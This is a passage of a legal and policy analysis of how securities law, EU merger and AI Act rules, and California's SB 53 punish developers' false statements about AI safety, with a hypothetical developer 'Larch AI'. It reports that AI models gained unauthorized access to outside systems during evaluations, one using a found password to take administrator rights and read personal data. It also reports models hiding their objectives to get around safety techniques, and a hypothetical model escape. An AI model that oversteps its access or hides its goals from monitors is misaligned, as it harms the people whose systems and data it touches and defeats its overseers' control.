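The SEC also has to prove that the false statements were material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would likely see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Nate's false statements easily meet this test because automation was the reason to buy the shares. An app that needs a worker for every order costs far more to expand than one that doesn't.

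The importance of an event is harder to judge when it may not happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to another company. That company later bought it for $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold for less sued. The Supreme Court applied the TSC test to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

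Suppose Larch AI is worth $10 billion and its staff see a 3% chance that regulators will force it to withdraw Heron, which would wipe out $6 billion of that value. The expected loss is $180 million, or 1.8% of the company's value. An investor might well want to know about that, even though the withdrawal probably won't happen. At a probability of one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $600,000, and few investors would care. The test allows an unlikely AI accident to be material if the damage to the company would be large enough, though courts do not apply it as strict arithmetic.

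However, the damage has to affect the investment. If a failure of Heron would badly hurt strangers but nobody could trace the harm to Larch, a lie about the risk might be immaterial to a shareholder even though it is extremely important to everyone else.

*Basic* also made it easier for investors to sue as a group. When shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that buyers relied on public statements because the share price reflects them. A shareholder in a listed AI developer can therefore sue over a false statement in a system card without having read it. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

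### Why Presto paid no fine

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It listed on Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a shell company, and investors put in about $55.5 million as part of the deal. In five registration statements over the following months, Presto told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking".

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), Presto's own software turned the customer's speech into text, and an agent abroad, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The original version needed an agent for every order, while an improved version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, needed one for about 70% of orders. Before September 2022, every unit in commercial use relied on another company's technology, which Presto called "our technology".

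Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate of more than 95%, but this counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not by the agents abroad. Even by that definition, restaurants using Presto's own technology averaged 85%, the company said in December 2023. Safety figures have the same weakness. If Larch counted only requests written in English, it could report a 98% refusal rate that was accurate by its own definition and still mislead anyone who assumed it covered all requests.

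Several executives saw the problem, and one objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It had no established process for reviewing those filings, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

The SEC might have used messages like these to try to prove scienter. Instead, it found that Presto had violated section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence, and the reporting rules. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, citing Presto's financial condition, corrections and cooperation. The order names no executive as a respondent.

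Presto had little left with which to pay a fine. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and a week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors, including its former lender, had bought its assets. A fine would mostly have taken money from the company's creditors and from shareholders it had already misled. But Presto had kept about $49.8 million from the offering in September 2022. A company in the same position could reasonably conclude that it will pay nothing if it runs out of money before the SEC acts.

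Solvent defendants sometimes pay little too. The SEC alleged that GenesisAI, a startup, raised more than $5.3 million through crowdfunding while misstating its finances and potential customers. According to Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors*, the founder, Archil Cheishvili, agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up $59,184 without admitting the allegations. The two sums total about 2% of the money raised.

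### SolarWinds and the statement on its website

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. The American government blamed Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, for fraud.

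The central document was a "Security Statement" for customers that SolarWinds had kept on its website since 2017. It described limits on employees' access to the company's systems and rules requiring strong passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave administrator rights to far too many employees and tolerated weak passwords, including "solarwinds123". Brown had told colleagues in a 2018 presentation that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable".

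In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let the fraud claims over the Security Statement go ahead. He rejected SolarWinds's argument that the statement was for customers, reasoning that investors could read a public website too. He considered the alleged falsehoods "undeniably material" because security was vital to the customers who bought the company's software.

He dismissed most of the other claims. He found that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security were too vague for an investor to rely on, and that its filings had warned of cyberattacks starkly enough. He refused to use hindsight against the first announcement of the attack, which SolarWinds had written while it was still finding out what had happened. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity was a failure of "internal accounting controls",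 since that phrase refers to financial accounting. If other courts agree, the SEC will not be able to use the accounting rules to police an AI developer's safeguards.

The case never reached trial. The SEC reported a settlement in principle in July 2025, but in November it permanently dropped all the remaining claims. It said this did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. SolarWinds' shareholders had already settled a separate suit for $26 million in 2022.

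The ruling suggests that a safety framework on an AI developer's website can support a fraud claim by investors, even if the developer wrote it for regulators or the public. Whether it does depends heavily on the wording. If Larch writes that "only the ten people on our security team can copy Heron's weights", the sentence becomes false when an eleventh person gets access. If Larch then leaves it online and keeps selling shares, a manager who knows about the change is in roughly Brown's position. "We are committed to industry-leading security" would probably not support a claim, even if the security was poor.

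This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, as many already do in their frameworks. Frameworks also consist largely of promises, whereas the surviving claims against SolarWinds concerned its existing practices. The ruling has limited force as a precedent because Engelmayer assumed that the SEC's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and other courts do not have to follow him. Shareholders can still use the same argument despite the SEC's withdrawal, but they would have to prove more than the SEC would, including that the falsehood caused them to lose money.

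### Opinions and omissions

Developers often describe risk as a judgment, such as "we believe the risk is low". The Supreme Court considered this kind of statement in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors expect an opinion to have a reasonable basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Even if the company is sincere, it has left out a fact that would change how an investor understands the opinion. A company does not have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion,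 since investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence.

Suppose a company's registration statement included a "very low" risk rating like Anthropic's in February, which left out the contractor platforms. Investors could argue that they took the rating to cover every place the models ran. The company could answer that no risk review covers everything. The result would probably depend on what the company had said about the scope of its review, so a developer can protect itself by stating plainly what it did not examine.

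A company that offers no opinion is in a stronger position under Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued Macquarie Infrastructure, whose subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, for saying nothing about a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for the storage. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that silence alone could not support their claim. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had "dessert".

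Larch's investors may therefore have a private claim over Heron's undisclosed escape in March if the model card says "we test Heron in secure, isolated environments". The SEC can still penalize companies that leave required information out of their filings.

### Stricter rules for public offerings

A company that sells shares to the public loses some of this protection. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the omission of facts that the rules required the company to state, so a company can be liable even if it said nothing about the subject. SEC rules require a registration statement to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and a serious escape by the company's main product could easily be one of them.

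| Provision | Who can use it | Fault required | What investors can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC, and people who bought or sold shares | Scienter | Losses that the misstatement caused |
| Section 17(a)(2) | The SEC | Negligence | Nothing directly, though the SEC may collect money and pass it on |
| Section 11 | Buyers of shares issued under a misleading registration statement | None for the company; directors and underwriters escape if they investigated with reasonable care | The fall in value from the offering price |
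| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers from a seller who used a misleading prospectus | None for the buyer to prove; sellers escape if they show reasonable care | Their money back with interest, in return for the shares |

Section 12(a)(2) provides a form of rescission. Suppose Larch sells shares at $40 and the price drops to $25 after investors learn the true refusal rate. A buyer who still owns a share can return it and ask for the $40. If the seller proves that a general fall in the market caused $5 of the drop, it can subtract that amount. The buyer then gets $35 plus interest for a share worth $25. Under section 11, the same buyer would keep the share and receive $10. Since 1995, share buyers have been unable to recover losses that the seller proves had another cause, a limit that does not apply to an insurer that rescinds a policy.

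The Supreme Court held in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995) that section 12(a)(2) applies only to public offerings, so it would not have helped Nate's investors. They needed to use Rule 10b-5 or ordinary fraud law, which meant proving what Saniger knew. In a private suit under Rule 10b-5, investors must describe facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Outsiders rarely have such facts about an AI developer unless an employee or a journalist supplies them.

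A 1995 statute usually protects listed companies from lawsuits over predictions that they accompany with meaningful warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs). A developer's predictions about its safeguards therefore carry more legal risk in an IPO prospectus than in a later annual report.

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the misleading registration statement. Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early backers start selling unregistered shares on the same exchange. Section 11 claims also expire no later than three years after the offering, and investors might not discover a false statement about training data by then.

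### How often fraud comes to light

Whether this liability deters lying depends on how often someone proves the lie and how much the company then loses. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how often fraud comes to light. Because nobody can directly count the frauds that stay hidden, the paper uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, which forced all of its clients to find new auditors. The new auditors and everyone else had good reason to examine those clients closely.

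Suppose this scrutiny exposed fraud at nine of every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at three of every 100 similar companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny was catching a third of the frauds. The actual result was similar, with about two thirds of frauds going undetected. The researchers concluded that around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year (range 7% to 14%). The true detection rate is lower than a third if the new auditors also missed some frauds, and higher if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, though the researchers found little sign that they were.

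The same three economists had earlier studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. Journalists exposed others, as they did with Nate. This suggests that, for AI developers, protecting employees who speak up may matter more than how many investigators the SEC has.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, estimated the reputational losses of 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. It added up the falls in each company's share price as news of the misconduct came out, then subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the fall that only corrected the price for the earlier misstatements. It attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and others would now deal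 with the company only on worse terms.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and a further $3.08. On average, legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional $3.08 and lost reputation for $2.71, more than seven times as much. The reputational loss is calculated by subtracting the other estimates from the total, so it includes any errors in them, but it would still exceed the penalties even if those estimates were off by a good deal.

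The two results come from different samples, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. A company that sells shares at an inflated price gains a dollar for each dollar of exaggeration. If it has a one-in-three chance of exposure, its expected legal penalty is about 12 cents per dollar gained, and its expected total loss, including reputational damage, is about $1.03. Under the expected-penalty condition, legal penalties alone would fall far short of deterring the fraud, but adding the reputational loss would make it just barely unprofitable.

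Concern for reputation may do less to deter false statements about AI safety. Customers and investors punish a company that has cheated people like them. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), a study of British financial firms by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, found that reputational losses were almost nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but found no such loss when it had hurt only third parties. A developer that lies about its product's accuracy can expect its customers to leave, but the market may punish it much less for lying about a danger to the general public, which would make legal penalties more important.

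### Who pays for a settlement

The company and its insurers usually pay to settle investor suits, while the managers who lied may pay nothing. Critics argue that today's shareholders therefore compensate people who bought shares during the fraud, and that these are often the same people. In *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006), the law professor John Coffee argued that investors with diversified holdings mostly transfer money to themselves and lose some of it to lawyers. If an investment fund is owed $10 million from a settlement that also lowers the value of its shares by $10 million, the fund ends up worse off after fees.

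The criticism is strongest for listed companies that issued no shares during the fraud. It is much weaker for a public offering, because the company received the buyers' money and a refund takes back what it gained. Shareholders who expect to bear the cost also have a reason to choose more careful directors. Coffee proposed making managers pay more, and the SEC is suing Saniger, the person who allegedly lied. It has asked the court to make him surrender his profits, pay a penalty and stay out of the management of public companies.

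Managers already suffer more than the circularity argument implies. In a second 2008 study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom the authorities held responsible for financial misstatements. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal charges. But these people had been caught, and a manager who expects a two-thirds chance of escaping detection may still take the risk.

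### What frontier developers tell investors

By December 2026 several frontier developers were listed or belonged to listed companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta trains its own models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the owner of xAI. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially in June. Investors cannot rely on a confidential draft, so in practice liability for it begins when the company publishes a version.

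Section 11 is potentially the most expensive rule that applies to a developer's description of its own models. If Anthropic's registration statement contained a material error, and its discovery pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion, roughly 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

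*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a more specific disclosure in the filing, that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Under *Omnicare*, investors could challenge that statement if Anthropic had barely looked for such evidence or had left out contrary findings by its own staff. Nothing public suggests that it did either. But Anthropic now has a much stronger financial reason to describe the incidents accurately than it had when it first wrote about them on its website.

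Warnings protect the company that gives them, as they protected SolarWinds, but they can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. The next month its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, a federal appeals court revived their suit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer that warns its monitoring "may" become less reliable could be liable if its records show that the monitoring has already failed.

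Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger and treated alignment as a mostly ordinary business problem to look like a normal company. A lawsuit on those grounds would be difficult, because a choice of tone is not a false statement and the filing includes the most alarming sentence. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about risks to anyone but investors, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The filing has this gap because the materiality test covers only what a shareholder would want to know.

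Investors have sued technology companies over claims about AI. In June 2025, for instance, Apple's shareholders sued over its statements about when new AI features for Siri would be ready. No court appears to have ruled yet on a frontier developer's statements to investors about the safety of its models. This is unsurprising because Anthropic's shares had been trading for only a few weeks by early December, and investors seldom sue before the share price has dropped.

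Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that SpaceX's IPO terms ban class actions by investors and send disputes to arbitration or Texas's Business Court. An investor who lost $2,000 because of a false statement about one of xAI's models would have little reason to pursue the claim alone. Lawyers expect investors to challenge the terms, which no court has tested. They also point out that SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations.

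## Misleading a regulator about what is technically possible: Facebook, WhatsApp and the EU AI Act

Regulators often have to ask a company what its technology can do because they don't have time to find out themselves. In 2017 the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading answers to such a question. The EU's AI Act now gives the Commission a similar power over AI developers, and the maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is three times as high.

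### What Facebook said about matching accounts

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014 for more than $19 billion. WhatsApp's sales were too small to bring the deal under the EU's merger rules automatically. But three member states would have reviewed it separately, so Facebook asked the Commission for a single review, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains.

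One issue was whether Facebook could link a person's accounts on the two services. If it could, it might combine the two networks and make it harder for smaller rivals to attract users. Facebook said it would be unable to match accounts reliably and automatically, because it identified people by a Facebook ID and WhatsApp identified them by phone number. It told the Commission this in the merger notification form and again in reply to a written request. Other parties disputed the claim, but the Commission accepted it and approved the merger on October 3, 2014.

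In June 2016 Facebook sent the European Commission a paper about planned product improvements. These relied on a form of user matching that Facebook described as "not widely available in 2014", according to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. The Commission asked for an explanation within a month and obtained internal documents. That August, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded in *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it.

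Facebook might have argued that a method that worked for only some users was not "reliable", but it never tested that defense. In March 2017 it acknowledged that it had negligently provided incorrect or misleading information.

### How the Commission set the fine

The EU Merger Regulation allows fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide turnover for incorrect or misleading information. Facebook's 2016 turnover was almost $28 billion, so the maximum fine for each infringement was about $280 million, or roughly €250 million at that year's exchange rate. The Commission treated the notification form and the later reply as two infringements, and the law firm CMS's *EU Commission enforces obligation to provide correct and complete information* notes that the Commission can impose a fine for each. It could therefore have fined Facebook up to about €500 million.

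The fine was about 22% of that maximum, 0.4% of Facebook's turnover, and less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. It was still far larger than any earlier fine for the same offense. The rules in force before 2004 had capped fines at €50,000 per infringement, and the highest total fine had been €100,000.

The regulation covers information that a company supplies "intentionally or negligently". The Commission found that Facebook's staff knew about the matching, and that the company knew its legal duties and how important the question was to the review. It concluded that the breach was "at least negligent", so it did not have to decide whether anyone had meant to deceive it. Facebook maintained that its errors were not intentional, TechCentral reported, and did not appeal. Investors suing for fraud over the same statement would have had to prove scienter.

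The Commission also did not have to show that the answer had changed its decision, because the duty to give correct information applies whether or not the information affects the outcome. Companies under this duty therefore lack the materiality defense that suppliers to the American government have under *Escobar*.

Facebook received a lower fine because it cooperated. It admitted the infringement and waived its rights to see the Commission's file and have an oral hearing, which shortened the case. The Commission's announcement gives no figure for the reduction. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, it should have been modest, because the Commission had already collected Facebook's internal documents and sent it formal objections. A correction in 2015 would have justified a much larger reduction, because the Commission did not yet suspect anything. Bird & Bird ask whether companies in this position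 should come forward on their own, but without a published discount, a company cannot tell how much it would save.

### When the Commission can revoke an approval

The fine did not affect the approval of the merger. In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match accounts, and had found no threat to competition in messaging, social networking or online advertising. It therefore concluded that the false answer had not influenced the result. The European consumer organization BEUC was disappointed, and argued in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* that Facebook had hidden its real plans for users' data and that the Commission should have revised its decision.

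The Merger Regulation lets the Commission revoke an approval if it is "based on incorrect information" for which one of the companies is responsible, or if a company obtained it by deceit. This power is the public-law counterpart of rescission. An innocent error seems to be enough under the rule on incorrect information, as it can be when an insurer rescinds a policy in Illinois. But the approval must have depended on the error, and the approval of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp did not.

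Revocation also does less by itself than rescission, because it only sends the merger back for another review, without the usual deadlines. If the Commission then finds that the merger harms competition, it can order the company to sell what it bought. This would have been a drastic step against Facebook, which had owned WhatsApp for more than two and a half years when it was fined.

Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) records only one revocation on these grounds, in the 1999 merger of the French drug companies Sanofi and Synthélabo. The companies had failed to tell the Commission that their businesses overlapped in narcotic ingredients for medicines. After a new review, the Commission approved the merger again with conditions. Companies have little reason to fear a power that the regulator rarely uses, although the threat could still matter when an approval clearly rests on a single technical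 answer.

Two later fines involved products still in development, which are especially hard for outsiders to check. Mondaq reports that in 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million over its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. General Electric had said it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but a third party revealed that the company was already offering customers a 12-megawatt one. General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a corrected version before the Commission approved the deal, so the approval was not based on the false statement.

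In 2021 the Commission fined the laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million, also over an undisclosed project, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). Sigma-Aldrich had promised to sell part of its business so that the Commission would let Merck buy the company. It did not disclose a research project closely connected to that part, and the buyer of that part might otherwise have received the project.

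An AI developer's unreleased model is like General Electric's turbine in that staff may be planning products around it while the regulator knows only about the released version. The turbine came to light because customers had heard about it, but a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers who could reveal it.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission ask

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

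Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation or any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible for the reply.

Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations in July 2026, including access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model.

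Article 101 allows fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that does not comply with a request, refuses access for an evaluation or breaks the underlying safety rules, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by keeping silent or by lying to conceal a breach. Merger law, by contrast, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for completing a merger without approval but only 1% for misleading the Commission about it.

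Article 99(5) sets a separate limit on fines for giving false answers to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organizations that check some high-risk products before sale. For a large company, the limit is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. It applies, for example, if a developer sells a hiring tool and misleads a national authority about how the tool works.

| Rule | Who receives the false answer | Ceiling for a company with €20 billion in turnover | Ceiling for a company with €300 million in turnover |
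|---|---|---|---|
| Merger Regulation | The Commission, in a merger review | €200 million | €3 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | The Commission, about a general-purpose model | €600 million | €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 99(5) | A national authority or notified body | €200 million | €7.5 million |

Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. If the Commission fined the company with €20 billion in annual turnover the same share of the maximum as it fined Facebook, the fine for one false answer would be about €132 million, less than two and a half days' turnover. If the company had a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected fine would be €44 million. A developer could gain more than that by avoiding a short delay to an important model, so the fine might not deter a lie unless the Commission set it much closer to the maximum or the company also feared losing customers.

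The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so there is usually no approval to revoke. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power under Article 93 to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission uses this power to deal with a risk or a breach of the rules, and a false answer might justify such an order only if the true answer revealed a risk or breach.

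### What developers report under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Developers that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply.

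Under the safety chapter, signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a framework explaining how they assess and reduce systemic risks. They also submit a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time they release a model. The report describes the model, its expected uses, the results of risk assessments and evaluations, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must include any available reports from external evaluators. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe its justification for releasing the model no longer holds.

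Signatories also report serious incidents. They have two days to make an initial report if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment.

The model report contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office see what a test involved, but do little to verify the score. If Larch AI reports Heron's refusal rate as 98% when it is actually 91%, there is a 62% chance that all five samples show refusals. With 500 random samples, the AI Office would find about 45 failures on average, instead of the ten it would expect from the reported rate, and could easily see the difference. It would also need a way to check that Larch chose the samples at random.

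A false figure in a model report may be harder to punish than a false reply to a request, because Article 101's fine for misleading information is tied to requests under Article 91, and a signatory submits its model report without one. The Commission could argue that a developer that submitted a false report had not properly assessed its risks, which is itself a breach. Sending Larch a formal request to confirm the refusal rate would probably be simpler. If Larch repeated the 98% figure, it would then have given a false answer to a specific question.

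### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The EU has postponed some of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, considers them less simple than the title suggests. Providers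 of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

The Commission became more forceful after Anthropic's three incidents and another in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report from October).

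By November the Commission was asking follow-up questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules. The investigations would be about how the companies managed risk, and nothing public suggests either gave a false answer.

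The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment, Stanciuc reports. Even if the exemption applies, a misleading reply to the Commission might still be punishable, just as the fine on Facebook did not depend on whether its merger harmed competition. But the companies could argue that the Commission had no right to ask, because a request under Article 91 must be made to assess compliance with the Act.

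### Knowing what to ask

A specific question leaves a company less room to mislead. Suppose the AI Office asks Larch to describe how it contains its models during tests. Larch could accurately describe its secure test environment without mentioning Heron's escape in March, and its lawyers could argue that the answer was complete because nobody had asked about failures. If the AI Office instead asks for a list of every occasion since January on which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside system, an answer that omits the escape is incomplete.

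An Article 91 request creates a duty to speak, which gives the AI Office a considerable advantage over investors after *Macquarie v. Moab*. The AI Office can also use the request to set definitions, including the test, the model version and the period a figure has to cover, whereas Presto chose for itself which interventions to count.

Third parties were already disputing what Facebook said about integrating the services, which helped the Commission ask the right question. AI regulators sometimes get no such warning. An outsider would have had little reason to ask about the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off. A regulator could have covered those platforms with a broader request, such as one for a list of every setting in which people or software can use a model and the filters active in each. Anthropic's staff might then have found the gap while preparing the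 answer.

But the answer to a broad question depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. Article 101 requires at least negligence for a fine, so a company may escape one for an omission that a reasonably careful search would have missed. A company can also reply with thousands of pages and leave the regulator to find the important ones. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the enforcement team the EU announced in July had 38 people. That is only slightly more than one for each company that received the first requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organization Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

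Incident reports and tips can help the AI Office decide what to investigate. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, though Benifei may have been objecting to when the notice arrived. The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. An employee who knows about Heron's escape could give the AI Office the date and the name of the affected company, which would let it ask a question that Larch cannot truthfully avoid.

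The Commission can check some answers itself under Article 92. For example, it could run test requests on Heron and find that the refusal rate is 91%. But an evaluation of the released model would not reveal what happened in March or how much computing power Larch used for training. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several European organizations and researchers argued that the most demanding duties under the Act depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

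Without such checks, the AI Office may not discover a false answer as easily as the Commission did with Facebook. Facebook could not use account matching in a public product without revealing that it was possible, whereas an AI developer that conceals an incident or understates how dangerous a model is never has to launch anything that would expose the lie.

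## California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans certain false statements by AI developers whether or not anyone has asked for the information. In most cases, the European Commission can fine developers for misleading it only if it has asked them a question. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so they can be penalized for breaking some of their promises. But the maximum penalty is small compared with what a developer might gain by lying, and the state has no routine way to check developers' claims.

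### What the ban covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) forbids all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (including affiliates' revenue), also may not make such a statement about whether they have followed their own frontier AI frameworks. The text does not limit the ban to formal documents, so it seems to cover blog posts, interviews and confidential reports to the state as well as system cards.

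The subject of the statement matters more than where the developer makes it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
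- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

A developer can therefore lie about its training data, how it protects customers' privacy or its model's medical accuracy without breaking this rule, though it may break other rules.

Larch AI's claim that Heron refuses 98% of requests for help with biological weapons is about a subject the ban covers. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. Larch could argue that the requests Heron wrongly answered asked only for textbook biology, and that the error was therefore unrelated to catastrophic risk. An expert would have to read Heron's answers to settle this.

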